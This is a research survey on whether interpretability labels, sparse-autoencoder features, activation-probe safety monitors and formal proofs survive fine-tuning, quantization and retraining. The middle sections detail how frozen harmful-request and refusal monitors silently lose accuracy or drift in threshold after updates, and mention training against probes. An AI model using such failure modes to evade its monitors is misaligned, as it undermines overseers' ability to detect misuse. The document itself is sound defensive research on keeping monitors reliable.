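Comparing neurons requires no SAE, so it tests more directly whether the network has changed. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five versions of GPT-2 trained from different seeds. For each neuron in one version, they found the neuron in each other version whose activations correlated with it most closely over 100 million tokens. Some correlation would appear even if individual neurons had no special role, so they computed a baseline by repeating the search after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer. They called a neuron universal if its average correlation exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5.

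In the medium-sized GPT-2, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3 per cent) passed the threshold for universality, compared with 4.2 per cent in the small one. Universal neurons usually had clear meanings. Some responded to medical text, for example, and others responded when the previous token contained a comma. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary, but they chose favourable conditions, with the same architecture and the same data. A model retrained on new data would probably share fewer neurons with the old one.

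Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed the small models through training. The share of neurons that were universal grew from 4.7 per cent a quarter of the way through to 5.7 per cent at three quarters, and over 80 per cent of universal neurons were still universal at later checkpoints. In the last two layers the figure was above 90 per cent, while layers 3 to 5 changed more. This makes universal neurons good candidates for lasting labels, but the test only shows that a neuron still has a counterpart in another model, not that it still responds as it did before. Wilam compared a model with an earlier version of it and found that most of the neurons responding strongly to a piece of grammar dropped out of that group during training.

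### Base models and their fine-tuned versions

Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, so researchers would like to keep using one after the model is fine-tuned. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues trained SAEs on base models and applied them to the chat models fine-tuned from those base models. They replaced the chat model's activations at a middle layer with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much the model's predictions worsened. In Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the base SAE did almost as well as one trained on the chat model itself.

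The transfer failed on unusually long activation vectors, which occurred mostly at line breaks and the marker that opens a text. These were less than 1 per cent of all vectors, but they caused errors that spread, so Kissane and colleagues left them out of most tests. The transfer also failed completely on the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much during fine-tuning. For Mistral, training the base SAE on another 5 million tokens fixed the failure on long vectors and made the SAE about as good as one trained from scratch on 800 million. Kissane and colleagues did not check whether its features remained as interpretable.

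Later results with Gemma models show why an SAE's average quality is not enough to judge whether it still works after retraining. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that a base SAE increased the loss of Gemma-2-2B by 0.863 and that of its chat version by 0.886. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also found similar losses with a base SAE and one that had received extra training on chat data. But the base SAE reconstructed the refusal direction with a cosine of 0.86, an angle of about 31 degrees, while the SAE with extra training reached 0.98, or about 11 degrees. An error in one direction barely changes an average over ordinary text, even if that direction matters for safety.

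Conversely, some features may carry over even when the sparse autoencoder as a whole performs poorly, according to *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, which also found that transfer depends on the model and the fine-tuning. Researchers already rely on transfer in large models. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they trained an SAE with about two million features on the base model of GPT-4o and used it to study the fine-tuned versions. Given the results for refusal, each feature that supports a safety conclusion needs its own check on the fine-tuned model.

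Another method, the crosscoder, learns one dictionary of features for both models and gives each feature a separate decoder column for each model. A feature can appear to be new in the chat model, because its base-model column is close to zero, even when the base model also uses it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) explains that the penalty that keeps features sparse can push the base-model column to zero in such cases. One can check for this by testing whether the feature's chat column, suitably scaled, also helps to reconstruct the base model's activations.

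### Rounding the weights

Quantization changes a network without training it, by rounding its weights to fewer bits. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) tested whether interpretations survive this, using a frozen SAE on Gemma-2-2B. Duan rounded the weights to between 8 and 4 bits, ran the original and rounded models on the same tokens, and calculated the correlation between each feature's activations in the two models. Features counted as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9, damaged if it was below 0.5, and degraded if it was in between. Perplexity is a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

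| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Survived | Degraded | Damaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

Rounding to 7 bits improved the model's predictions but degraded nearly a fifth of the features. Rounding to 6 bits degraded about half, and it also improved perplexity in a second test that gave the model more context. These improvements are hard to interpret because perplexity was very high even before rounding (459 in the main test and 46 in the second), but this doesn't affect the feature results. As a control, Duan compared a smaller unrounded model with itself and found no change.

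How many features survive depends on the threshold. In the smaller model at 6 bits, 62 per cent of features survived at a threshold of 0.9, compared with 80 per cent at 0.8 and 44 per cent at 0.95. Features with high peak activations survived much more often. In Gemma at 6 bits, 92 per cent of the quarter with the highest peaks survived, compared with 5 per cent of the quarter with the lowest. Duan used the simplest form of rounding, and the more careful methods common in deployment may do less damage. Duan also did not test whether the degraded features still work for monitoring or steering.

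### Circuits

An algorithm can stay the same while the components that carry it out change. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked circuits in the Pythia language models through 300 billion tokens of training. One task was to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". In the circuit for this task, some attention heads detect the repeated name. Others steer attention away from it, and "name-mover" heads then copy the remaining name to the output. Another group lowers the probability of names that have already appeared.

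In Pythia-160M, one head became a name-mover after about 4 billion training tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. Another head, which predicted the next item in a sequence, lost that role late in training just as a head six layers later took it over. The model's performance stayed steady throughout. Tigges and colleagues also disrupted the heads responsible for each step of the name algorithm to measure how much that step contributed at each checkpoint. The contributions stayed roughly constant once the circuit had formed, generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the heads that produce the final answer.

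These were simple tasks that even small models can learn, and Tigges and colleagues tracked the algorithm itself only for the name task. They expect that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, may behave differently. They did not study fine-tuning. Some of the changes they found in which components make up a whole circuit could also come from the search tool, since Anani and colleagues cite evidence that rewording the prompts is enough to change its results.

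### What stays stable, and at what level

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish several ways two networks can be alike: they can compute the same function, use the same algorithm, contain the same information, or have individual components that play the same roles. The evidence suggests that the more specific an interpretation is, the less likely it is to survive retraining.

Interpretations of single units are the least likely to survive retraining. Training from a new seed puts the units in a different order, and only a few per cent of them have a close counterpart anywhere in the new network. In continued training, each unit stays in the same position but can stop performing its earlier function.

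Directions last better, at least through fine-tuning, after which SAEs trained on the base model often still work. Between separately trained models, old directions generally need to be mapped into the new model. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, did this with a fitted affine map (a matrix plus a constant shift) and could transfer SAE features even between models of different sizes. A subspace can recur even when no single feature within it does, but then only a vaguer label is justified.

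The algorithm seems to be the level of description that best survives retraining, though the evidence is narrow. It is also the least useful level for an interface, because we can know that a network copies the unrepeated name without knowing which numbers a downstream part should read. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that researchers who study a phenomenon across many seeds implicitly treat the details of each seed as noise. That is reasonable for a general theory of language models, but those details determine whether a monitor that reads one particular attention head will work.

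### Renewing a label

Suppose engineers have labelled a unit in a driving network "detects pedestrians". The label means that, with one particular set of weights, the unit activates when a pedestrian is present and rarely otherwise. Anyone who relies on the label to explain the car's behaviour also assumes that, with those same weights, later layers use the unit to respond to pedestrians.

After training from scratch with a new seed, the old label is no evidence of what the unit with the same number now represents. We can still use the hypothesis that some unit or direction in the new network represents pedestrians. After light fine-tuning, the old unit is the obvious first candidate, but the results for refusal and quantization show that good overall performance is not enough to confirm that it still represents pedestrians.

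To renew the label, the engineers can run the old and new networks on the same images and correlate the old unit's activations with the new candidate's. If the new network was trained from scratch, they would have to search the whole layer for the candidate and subtract a baseline, as Gurnee and colleagues did. A high correlation isn't enough, because it can hide rare failures. If a tenth of the images contain pedestrians and the new unit misses the 2 per cent of them who use wheelchairs, an on-off unit would still have a correlation of 0.99 with the old one. Correlation is also unaffected by changes of scale, which could move activations past a fixed threshold.

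The engineers therefore also need fresh labelled images, including unusual pedestrians and things that resemble pedestrians, such as cyclists and people on posters. They can use these images to measure how often the unit misses a pedestrian or activates without one at the threshold in use. To test the second claim, they can set the unit to zero and see whether the network's response to pedestrians weakens as much as it did before the update. Repeating the search with different images would show whether the choice of candidate depends on the images used.

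If no single unit passes, the network may still represent pedestrians along a direction that combines several units. If it does, the engineers have to move the label to that direction and rewrite any rule or range check that names the old unit.

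## What happens to a monitor trained on the old model?

An activation monitor raises an alert if its score, w·z + b, exceeds a threshold τ. After an update, developers can still use the old w, b and τ because z has the same number of entries. But the alerts may be wrong, even if the new model represents the monitored property as clearly as the old one did.

### Shifted scores and turned directions

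Suppose a monitor reads two coordinates of z, with w = (1, 0) and b = 0, so the score is the first coordinate. Harmless prompts cluster around (−1, 0) and harmful ones around (1, 0). Within each group, each coordinate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. With τ at 1.33, the monitor flags 1 per cent of harmless prompts and 37 per cent of harmful ones. The table shows how it performs after updates that shift all the vectors by the same amount or rotate them about the origin.

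| Effect of the update on z | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | AUC of the old probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1% | 37% | 0.92 |
| Moves every vector by (0, 5) | 1% | 37% | 0.92 |
| Moves every vector by (1, 0) | 9% | 75% | 0.92 |
| Moves every vector by (−1, 0) | 0.04% | 9% | 0.92 |
| Turns every vector by 60 degrees | 3% | 20% | 0.76 |
| Turns every vector by 90 degrees | 9% | 9% | 0.50 |

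A probe refitted to the new vectors would have an AUC of 0.92 in every row, because none of these updates brings the two groups closer together. After a shift along w, the old weights still rank the prompts as well as before, and only the threshold is wrong. After a 90-degree rotation, the old score contains no information about harm, so the monitor needs new weights, not just a new threshold. The largest movement in the table, by (0, 5), doesn't change the old monitor's scores because it is at right angles to w.

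Both effects appear in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). When the researchers kept refitting the probes during fine-tuning, the probes turned by up to about 90 degrees. When they kept the probe fixed, the scores of harmful and harmless text fell together until most harmful text scored below the boundary. In both cases, a newly fitted probe could still detect the property about as well as before. The fine-tuning used the probes' scores as a training signal, so ordinary updates may well move the representation less.

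### A benchmark of frozen monitors

Duan measured how ordinary updates affect monitors trained on the original model. The benchmark uses two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and four monitors. One detects harmful requests, another detects personal information such as names and addresses, and a third detects high-stakes situations, using artificial examples. The fourth, the refusal monitor, distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Each monitor had at most 1,000 examples, 70 per cent of them for training. Duan trained linear probes at six layers of the original model, with five probes per layer on different subsets of the training data, and then applied them unchanged to the updated models.

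Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization, three of which were available only for Qwen. Three were LoRA adapters, one each for following general instructions, refusing unsafe requests, and rewriting text without personal information. Another three were those adapters merged into the weights, and the last was a safety adapter trained on a 4-bit model with QLoRA. In total, there were 2,520 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and probe, which Duan calls cells. A fall in AUC of at least 0.05 counted as a large drop, and a probe whose AUC ended below 0.70 counted as unusable.

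| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Unusable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantization, standard 8-bit and 4-bit | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization, weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization, weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

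Quantization did much less damage here than it did to Gemma's SAE features, perhaps because these methods round more carefully. A probe also adds up thousands of coordinates, so small rounding errors may partly cancel.

As expected, merging an adapter made almost no difference, and nearly the same cells had large drops in the merged and unmerged versions. QLoRA did the most damage, although 4-bit quantization alone did little. But the comparison with LoRA is uneven because the QLoRA group contains only a safety adapter, while the LoRA group averages over three kinds of adapter.

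The rate of large drops varied as much between monitors as between updates. The privacy monitor had large drops in 57 per cent of cells, the harmful-request monitor in 36 per cent, the high-stakes monitor in 21 per cent and the refusal monitor in 8 per cent. These figures include the quantized models, which account for only 16 of the 768 large drops, so the privacy monitor's rate after fine-tuning alone must have been above 80 per cent.

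Duan suggests that specific details such as a phone number take up directions with little variance, which fine-tuning can easily displace. One of the adapters also changed how the model handles personal information. But the refusal monitor held up well even though one adapter trained the model to refuse, so retraining a behaviour doesn't always break its monitor. The privacy monitor also started with a lower median AUC, 0.85 compared with 0.99 for refusal.

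The refusal monitor's stability may not generalize. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, probes lost an average of 5 to 10 AUC points after the models underwent LoRA training on refusals, depending on the model and the fine-tuning. The test prompts came from XSTest, which Duan also used for the refusal monitor.

In 42 cells, Duan trained new probes on the updated model's activations, and they regained a median of 98 per cent of the AUC that the old probes had lost. A shift common to all prompts can't change the AUC, so the original losses must come from changes more like the turn in the example. Duan could also often repair the old probes without new labels by mapping the new vectors back to the old ones.

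The 2,520 cells are far from independent. All 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from eight adapters, four for each model, so the percentages are less certain than they would be if the cells were independent. Two further checks make it less likely that the result is an accident of the setup. Safety adapters trained with three different seeds had median AUC changes within 0.024 of each other. Probes that read the model's response instead of the prompt lost more AUC (−0.082 compared with −0.030 in a sample of 12 cells).

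### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

Duan's criteria measure only how well a monitor ranks prompts, so a monitor can pass them and still fail in use. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set a probe's threshold to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later public version and left the probe and threshold unchanged. They tested 16 such updates to models of up to 9 billion parameters and repeated two of them on a second dataset, for a total of 18 tests.

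The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one. The largest increase was from the base version of Mistral-7B to its instruction-tuned version, where the share of harmless prompts the monitor flagged rose from 1.01 per cent to 15.12 per cent. The share of harmful prompts it caught also rose, from 40 per cent to 79 per cent. The AUC barely changed, from 0.917 to 0.911.

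The opposite happened between two instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, v0.1 and v0.2. The share of harmful prompts the monitor caught fell from 74 to 37 per cent, while its AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. No AUC in the 18 tests changed by more than 0.0058, so every monitor would have met Duan's criteria.

Similarity measures did not predict the rise in false alarms either. Between the base versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, centered kernel alignment (CKA) was at least 0.993 at every layer tested, but the monitor's false-alarm rate roughly tripled.

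The false-alarm rate changed mostly because the scores shifted and their spread changed. Shire and Kim took the old scores of harmless prompts, shifted and rescaled them to match the mean and standard deviation of the new scores, and counted how many exceeded the threshold. This estimated the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90 per cent of 63 tests at various layers. Shifting the scores without rescaling them did so in 73 per cent. Recomputing the threshold on harmless prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to its target, but this does not necessarily restore the old detection rate.

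Eight of the ten increases came from the first group of nine tests, which all started from a base model. In these tests, Shire and Kim gave the instruction-tuned models raw text, without the chat format they normally receive. In the other nine tests, the instruction-tuned models received their normal format, and all but one of the original models had already gone through some post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. Only three of these tests failed, including the one that started from a base model. Because the two groups differ in both the type of update and the input format, the experiment can't separate their effects. Shire and Kim cite a concurrent study that also found smaller threshold errors when the starting model had already been post-trained. With a threshold set to flag 5 per cent of harmless prompts, six of the 18 tests failed instead of eleven.

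They also fine-tuned one Mistral model with LoRA on three datasets. On a logarithmic scale, the two safety datasets disturbed the false-alarm rate five to seven times as much as the general-instruction dataset did. The disturbance was largest after 25 steps, the shortest run. With one of the safety datasets, the average vector of harmless prompts moved at about 88 degrees to the probe's direction in those 25 steps. It moved so far that even the small part of the movement along the probe's direction mattered, and the share of harmful prompts flagged at that layer rose by 27 percentage points.

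The median loss of AUC in these LoRA runs was about 0.009, a quarter of Duan's figure. The two studies used different models, data and amounts of training, and Shire and Kim cannot say which of these differences explains the gap. Fine-tuning can spoil the ranking, but how often it does so is less certain.

### Predicting which monitors will fail

Duan also tested whether developers could predict which monitors an update would damage. The predictors were standard machine-learning models, such as random forests. They used only information available before anyone tests the updated model: the type of update, the monitor, the layer, the old probe's accuracy, and geometric measures such as the distance between the two classes' average vectors. Duan compared them with simple lookup tables, which might predict the average change that the same type of update caused at the same layer.

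Duan tested how well the predictions carried over to new cases by holding out all the cells for one update, monitor, model or family of updates at a time. The scores below are Spearman correlations, which are 1 if the predicted order of damage is exactly right and 0 if it is unrelated to the true order.

| Held out | Best lookup table | Best predictor | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 | +0.092 |
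| One monitor | 0.617 | 0.669 | +0.053 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 | +0.026 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 | +0.136 |

Duan decided beforehand that a useful predictor should gain at least 0.05. The predictor gained less than that when Duan held out a whole model. The study had only two models, which left the predictor just one to learn from, so the benchmark is weak evidence of how it would do on an unfamiliar model. The gain for new monitors is also uncertain. It barely exceeds 0.05, and Duan compared the best of several combinations of predictor and input information with the best lookup table, which gave the predictor more chances to do well by luck.

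Most of the accuracy came from basic facts about the update, monitor and layer. In one comparison, these facts alone gave a correlation of 0.67, and adding the old probe's accuracy and the geometric measures raised it to 0.70.

Even an imperfect ranking can save work. Developers who could recheck only 30 per cent of the cells would find up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops by starting with the cells the predictor ranked riskiest than by using the alternatives Duan tried. Duan recommends using the predictor to decide what to test first, not to replace testing.

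### When training continues

Probes can fail when a model keeps training. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, fitted probes to small language models partway through training and then let the training continue. Within 1,500 steps, the probes' accuracy fell to near chance in all three runs. A map from the new vectors to the old ones, fitted without labels, restored that accuracy, which shows that the models had kept the information. Probes also failed on models trained from a different seed, in all six pairs Dingeto tested.

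This makes a fixed probe a poor way to monitor a model during training. If the probe's score falls, the model may be losing the property or may only be representing it differently. Developers can tell which only by refitting or realigning the probe as training proceeds.

Refitting does not always help. In another experiment, Dingeto trained Pythia-160M with an extra objective that made it easy for a probe to tell from a middle layer which of 64 common words had recently appeared in the text. Dingeto then removed the objective, continued training, and fitted new probes at each checkpoint. Their AUC was 0.98 to 0.99 at the start, 0.83 to 0.85 after 250 steps, and 0.79 to 0.81 after 2,000. Probes on a comparison model trained without the objective scored 0.77 to 0.79. Nearly all of the added readability had disappeared, and no linear probe at that layer could recover it.

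The experiment had one run per condition, and the extra readability was artificial. But like the third unit in the two-unit network, it illustrates the risk that training may put no pressure on a model to preserve information its output does not depend on. Duan's high recovery rate is therefore good evidence about the four properties in that benchmark, which the models probably use for other purposes, but weaker evidence about a property that a model uses little.

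### How developers build and maintain probes

Deployed monitors are usually specific to one model. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a detector that applies a fixed policy to one target model and needs access to that model's activations. According to *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, from Qualcomm's AI research group, a new model may require collecting labelled activations, choosing a layer, and fitting and validating another probe. The paper proposes describing each input by its distances to a shared set of examples instead, so that one probe can work on several models.

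Google DeepMind's work on monitoring Gemini gives an idea of how much there is to repeat after a model update. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe with 100 different seeds and kept the one with the lowest error on validation data. They also used validation data to choose the threshold, weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Their main tests varied the prompts, using longer texts, conversations of several turns, and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). The monitored model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, stayed the same, so these tests don't measure whether a probe still works after the model is updated.

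Developers repeating this procedure for a new version can reuse labels that describe only the prompt. Whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack does not depend on the model, so they only have to run the same prompts through the new version. That can still be expensive for long prompts. Kramár and colleagues found that training probes on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, and they designed probes that work on long prompts after training only on short ones. A probe that judges the model's responses needs new labels, because the new version will write different responses.

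The threshold deserves as much attention as the weights. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary short prompts in their tests. If an update raised that rate fifteenfold, as one did for Mistral, the probe would flag about one ordinary prompt in ten. They also studied a system in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8 per cent of the total, to a language model. A shift in the probe's scores would change which prompts it passes on, and therefore the system's cost and errors.

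Researchers who have tested updates generally recommend checking the monitor after each one. Duan advises revalidating it after any fine-tuning and making quick spot checks after quantization. Shire and Kim recommend remeasuring the false-alarm rate at the threshold in use after every update. They also cite Das and Fioretto, who advise retraining probes after fine-tuning and recalibrating them after model updates. These recommendations don't show how consistently laboratories follow them.

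The recommendations also rest on a narrow set of experiments. None of the updated models had more than 14 billion parameters, and most of the monitors detected harmful requests or a few related properties in public datasets. Representations in larger models might be more stable or less stable, and a monitor for deception, for example, might behave differently from one for harmful requests.

Developers may not notice that a monitor has failed unless they measure its performance again. They can check it with little effort by keeping the harmless prompts originally used to set the threshold, running them through the new model and counting the alerts. Across 156 combinations of update and layer, this check caught 94 per cent of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, and wrongly flagged 11 per cent of the others. A check based on large drops in AUC caught only 2 per cent.

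Testing a monitor on harmless prompts, however, cannot show how many attacks it misses. After the update from Mistral v0.1 to v0.2, the monitor flagged fewer harmful prompts and far fewer harmless ones. Its operators would have seen fewer alerts, as they would if there had been fewer attacks. To tell whether the monitor was missing attacks, they would need to test it on the new model using prompts they already know to be harmful.

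## How much of a formal proof survives?

A formal proof is less likely than an activation monitor to fail unnoticed, because it depends on explicit conditions on the weights that a verification tool can check after retraining. If all the conditions hold, the new network is guaranteed to have the proven property. If any condition fails, the network may still have the property, but the old proof no longer establishes it.

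### Checking one layer at a time

Cheng and Yan start from a network f(x) = gₙ(…g₁(x)…) that a tool has already verified for a set of inputs D_in and a set of safe outputs D_out. The tool has stored one set of values for each layer, S₁ to Sₙ, such that

- g₁(x) lies in S₁ for every x in D_in,
- gᵢ₊₁(z) lies in Sᵢ₊₁ for every z in Sᵢ,
- Sₙ lies inside D_out.

Any permitted input therefore produces activations in S₁, then in S₂, and so on, ending in a safe output. The sets usually include activations the network can't produce, because the tool builds them from simple shapes, such as one interval per unit.

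Fine-tuning replaces each layer gᵢ with gᵢ′. The old sets still prove the property if g₁′ maps D_in into S₁, each gᵢ′ in between maps Sᵢ₋₁ into Sᵢ, and gₙ′ maps Sₙ₋₁ into D_out. Each condition involves only one layer, so the n checks can run at the same time on different computers. The check on layer 5, for example, starts from all of S₄ and does not need the results for layers 1 to 4. This is assume-guarantee reasoning with a contract between each pair of adjacent layers.

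Sets that are larger than necessary can remain valid after small changes. In Cheng and Yan's example with two inputs between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic bounded a second-layer unit by 12. If the inputs can go up to 1.1, interval arithmetic gives 12.4, which exceeds the old bound. But an exact calculation through the two layers gives 6.2, so the old set is still large enough. Exact methods are too slow for most complete networks, but they can often handle a layer or two.

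Engineers can also keep only some of the sets. In a six-layer network, they might keep S₂ and S₄ and check the layers in pairs. Each check is harder, but the values after layers 1, 3 and 5 can change freely. If fine-tuning swapped two units in layer 3 and layer 4 compensated, the pairwise checks could pass where the single-layer checks failed.

When a layer's values no longer fit into the next set, the tool can enlarge that set and follow it through the later layers. If the enlarged set fits inside one of the old sets at a later layer, the old proof covers the remaining layers. Otherwise, the tool has to check whether the network can reach the added region, and in the worst case it must verify the whole network again.

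Cheng and Yan tried this on a one-tenth-scale car that uses a camera to follow a track. Its network takes an image and outputs the horizontal position of the next point to steer towards. They fine-tuned the network four times in succession, and the old property held each time. Rechecking took 37.5, 4.2, 4.7 and 8.5 per cent of the original verification time. The first figure is high because the original verification had been quick. These percentages include only the slower of two parts that can run in parallel, so the total computation may have been up to twice as large.

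These conditions were favourable. The method is meant for fine-tuning with a very small learning rate, such as 0.001, and the team froze the convolutional layers, which process the image. Verification tools could not handle those layers, so the proof began at their output, with ranges taken from recorded data plus a margin. Because the layers were frozen, their output for any given image was the same before and after each update. The experiment therefore shows that engineers can recheck the layers after a fixed interface with little work, but it did not test an interface that changes.

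### When the proof fails but the property holds

The two-unit network shows what can happen when the interface does move. The old network computes y = 2h₁ + h₂, where h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Suppose that x₁ and x₂ never differ by more than 2, and that safety requires y ≤ 6. Each hidden unit then lies between 0 and 2, so S₁ is the square [0, 2] × [0, 2]. Over this square the readout is at most 2×2 + 2 = 6, which proves the property. (The true maximum is 4, because the two units are never positive together.)

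The retrained network has h₁′ = 3·ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₂′ = 0.5·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and y′ = h₁′/3 + 4h₂′. Its hidden values range over [0, 6] and [0, 1], so they can fall outside the old square, and the first-layer check fails. The readout check also fails, because the new readout can reach 2/3 + 4×2 ≈ 8.67 over the old square. But y′ equals y for every input, so the property still holds.

We can restore the proof by applying the symmetry to the set. The new hidden vector is Mh, where M maps (a, b) to (3b, a/2), so the old square becomes the rectangle [0, 6] × [0, 1]. Every new hidden vector lies in this rectangle, and the new readout on this rectangle is at most 6/3 + 4×1 = 6. The same repair works for any invertible M that the upstream part applies and the downstream part undoes.

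Engineers can estimate M from the two networks' hidden vectors on some sample inputs, transform the old sets, and run the usual checks on the new weights. A bad estimate may make a check fail, but it cannot make a false proof pass. Since retraining rarely amounts to an exact symmetry, they would probably also have to widen the sets a little. In this tiny example, recomputing the ranges gives the same rectangle just as quickly. Transforming the old sets would save more time in a deep network whose original bounds took a long time to compute.

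The shape of the sets matters too. Reordering and rescaling turn an upright box into another upright box, but a rotation can tilt it. Enclosing a square rotated by 45 degrees in an upright box doubles the area, and the extra corners may make the proof fail. A zonotope, the shape made by applying a matrix and a shift to a cube, avoids this loss. As Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) explain in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, matrices and shifts turn one zonotope exactly into another.

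### Reusing the search instead of the bounds

Loose bounds often improve if the tool divides the problem into cases. For the old two-unit network, the bound of 6 is too loose to prove that y ≤ 5. But if the first unit is active, the second is zero and y = 2h₁ ≤ 4, and if the first is inactive, y = h₂ ≤ 2. Branch and bound repeats this division. The tool computes a bound, and if the bound does not prove the property, it picks a ReLU unit and treats "active" and "inactive" as separate cases. The cases form a tree, and the proof is complete when the tool has proved the property at the end of every branch.

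The same split also works for the retrained network, although all the ranges have changed. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool called IVAN, which keeps the old tree and recomputes the bounds at the ends of its branches with the new weights, splitting further where necessary. The proof is sound however much the weights have changed, because the branches together cover every combination of active and inactive units. IVAN also removes splits that did little to improve the old bounds, and gives priority to units that were useful to split before. In a small worked example, verifying the updated network took nine bound calculations from scratch, five with the old tree, and three with the pruned tree.

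IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as starting from scratch on image classifiers, and 3.8 times as fast on a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks. The largest speedup was 43-fold. The table shows the speedups for five image classifiers after rounding the weights to 16 or 8 bits, and after randomly changing every weight by up to 2, 5 or 10 per cent. A number below 1 means that IVAN was slower.

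| Network | 16-bit | 8-bit | Random 2% | Random 5% | Random 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, fully connected | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

The gains mostly shrink as the weights move further, because the old splits no longer suit the new network. Ugare and colleagues consider even the 2 per cent change larger overall than quantization or fine-tuning normally causes, but they did not test fine-tuned networks, and the networks they did test were small, with fewer than 10,000 units each. Training from scratch would probably leave little to reuse, because the tree refers to units by their position, and with a new seed the old splits would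 be close to arbitrary.

### Savings that apply to one network only

A verifier can reuse layer sets and search trees from an old network when it checks a new one. Other methods with similar names reuse work across different questions about the same network, so their speedups do not show how much of a proof survives retraining.

*Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2022) introduced one such method, based on proof templates. A template is a set T of values at some layer k for which the later layers provably give the right answer. To check whether a classifier keeps its label when a small patch of an image is altered, the tool computes the values that layer k could take. If they all lie inside T, it doesn't need to analyse the later layers. In a five-layer digit classifier, the values for a random patch fell inside the set of values for slight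 changes to all pixels in 61 per cent of cases at the first layer and 83 per cent at the fifth.

A template T at layer k depends only on the weights after that layer. If an update changes only earlier layers, T is still valid, but if it changes a later one, the tool must verify T again. Ugare, Singh and Misailovic later adapted templates to carry over to approximate versions of a network, such as quantized ones.

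In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) studied when templates are worth using on a single network. If a share ρ of the queries match a template at layer k of L, the tool saves about ρ(L − k)/L of the work. With 80 per cent matching at layer 2 of 7, it saves about 57 per cent, minus the work of building the templates and comparing queries with them.

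How many queries match depends largely on which ReLU units are unstable. A unit is unstable when the range of its input includes zero, so the tool has to allow for both active and inactive behaviour, which loosens all later bounds. A template that contains a query's values must have every unstable unit that the query has. Suppose 100 queries each make two of a layer's 200 units unstable. A template for all the queries needs only two unstable units if they are always the same two, but it needs all 200 if no two queries share one, and its bounds are then probably too loose to prove anything. Das and colleagues therefore measure the jointly stable neurons, the share of units that are stable in at least a given fraction of the queries.

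The share of jointly stable neurons usually predicted how well templates worked, but results varied widely with the layer, the dataset and the training method. At layer 2 of the MNIST networks, one training method designed for provable robustness gave a match rate of about 80 per cent, while another gave less than 60 per cent. In the main tests, almost no queries matched for a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training. Some early CIFAR-10 layers had many jointly stable neurons but few matches, so joint stability is not enough to ensure a high match rate.

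Das and colleagues built FastCert, a tool that tests templates on 200 sample queries per image and uses them only where it predicts they will save time. Across 48 combinations of network and verification method, it was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier approach, which always used one template at fixed layers and slowed some cases by up to 14 per cent. FastCert ran at 0.96 to 2.10 times the speed of verification without templates, averaging about 1.24 times.

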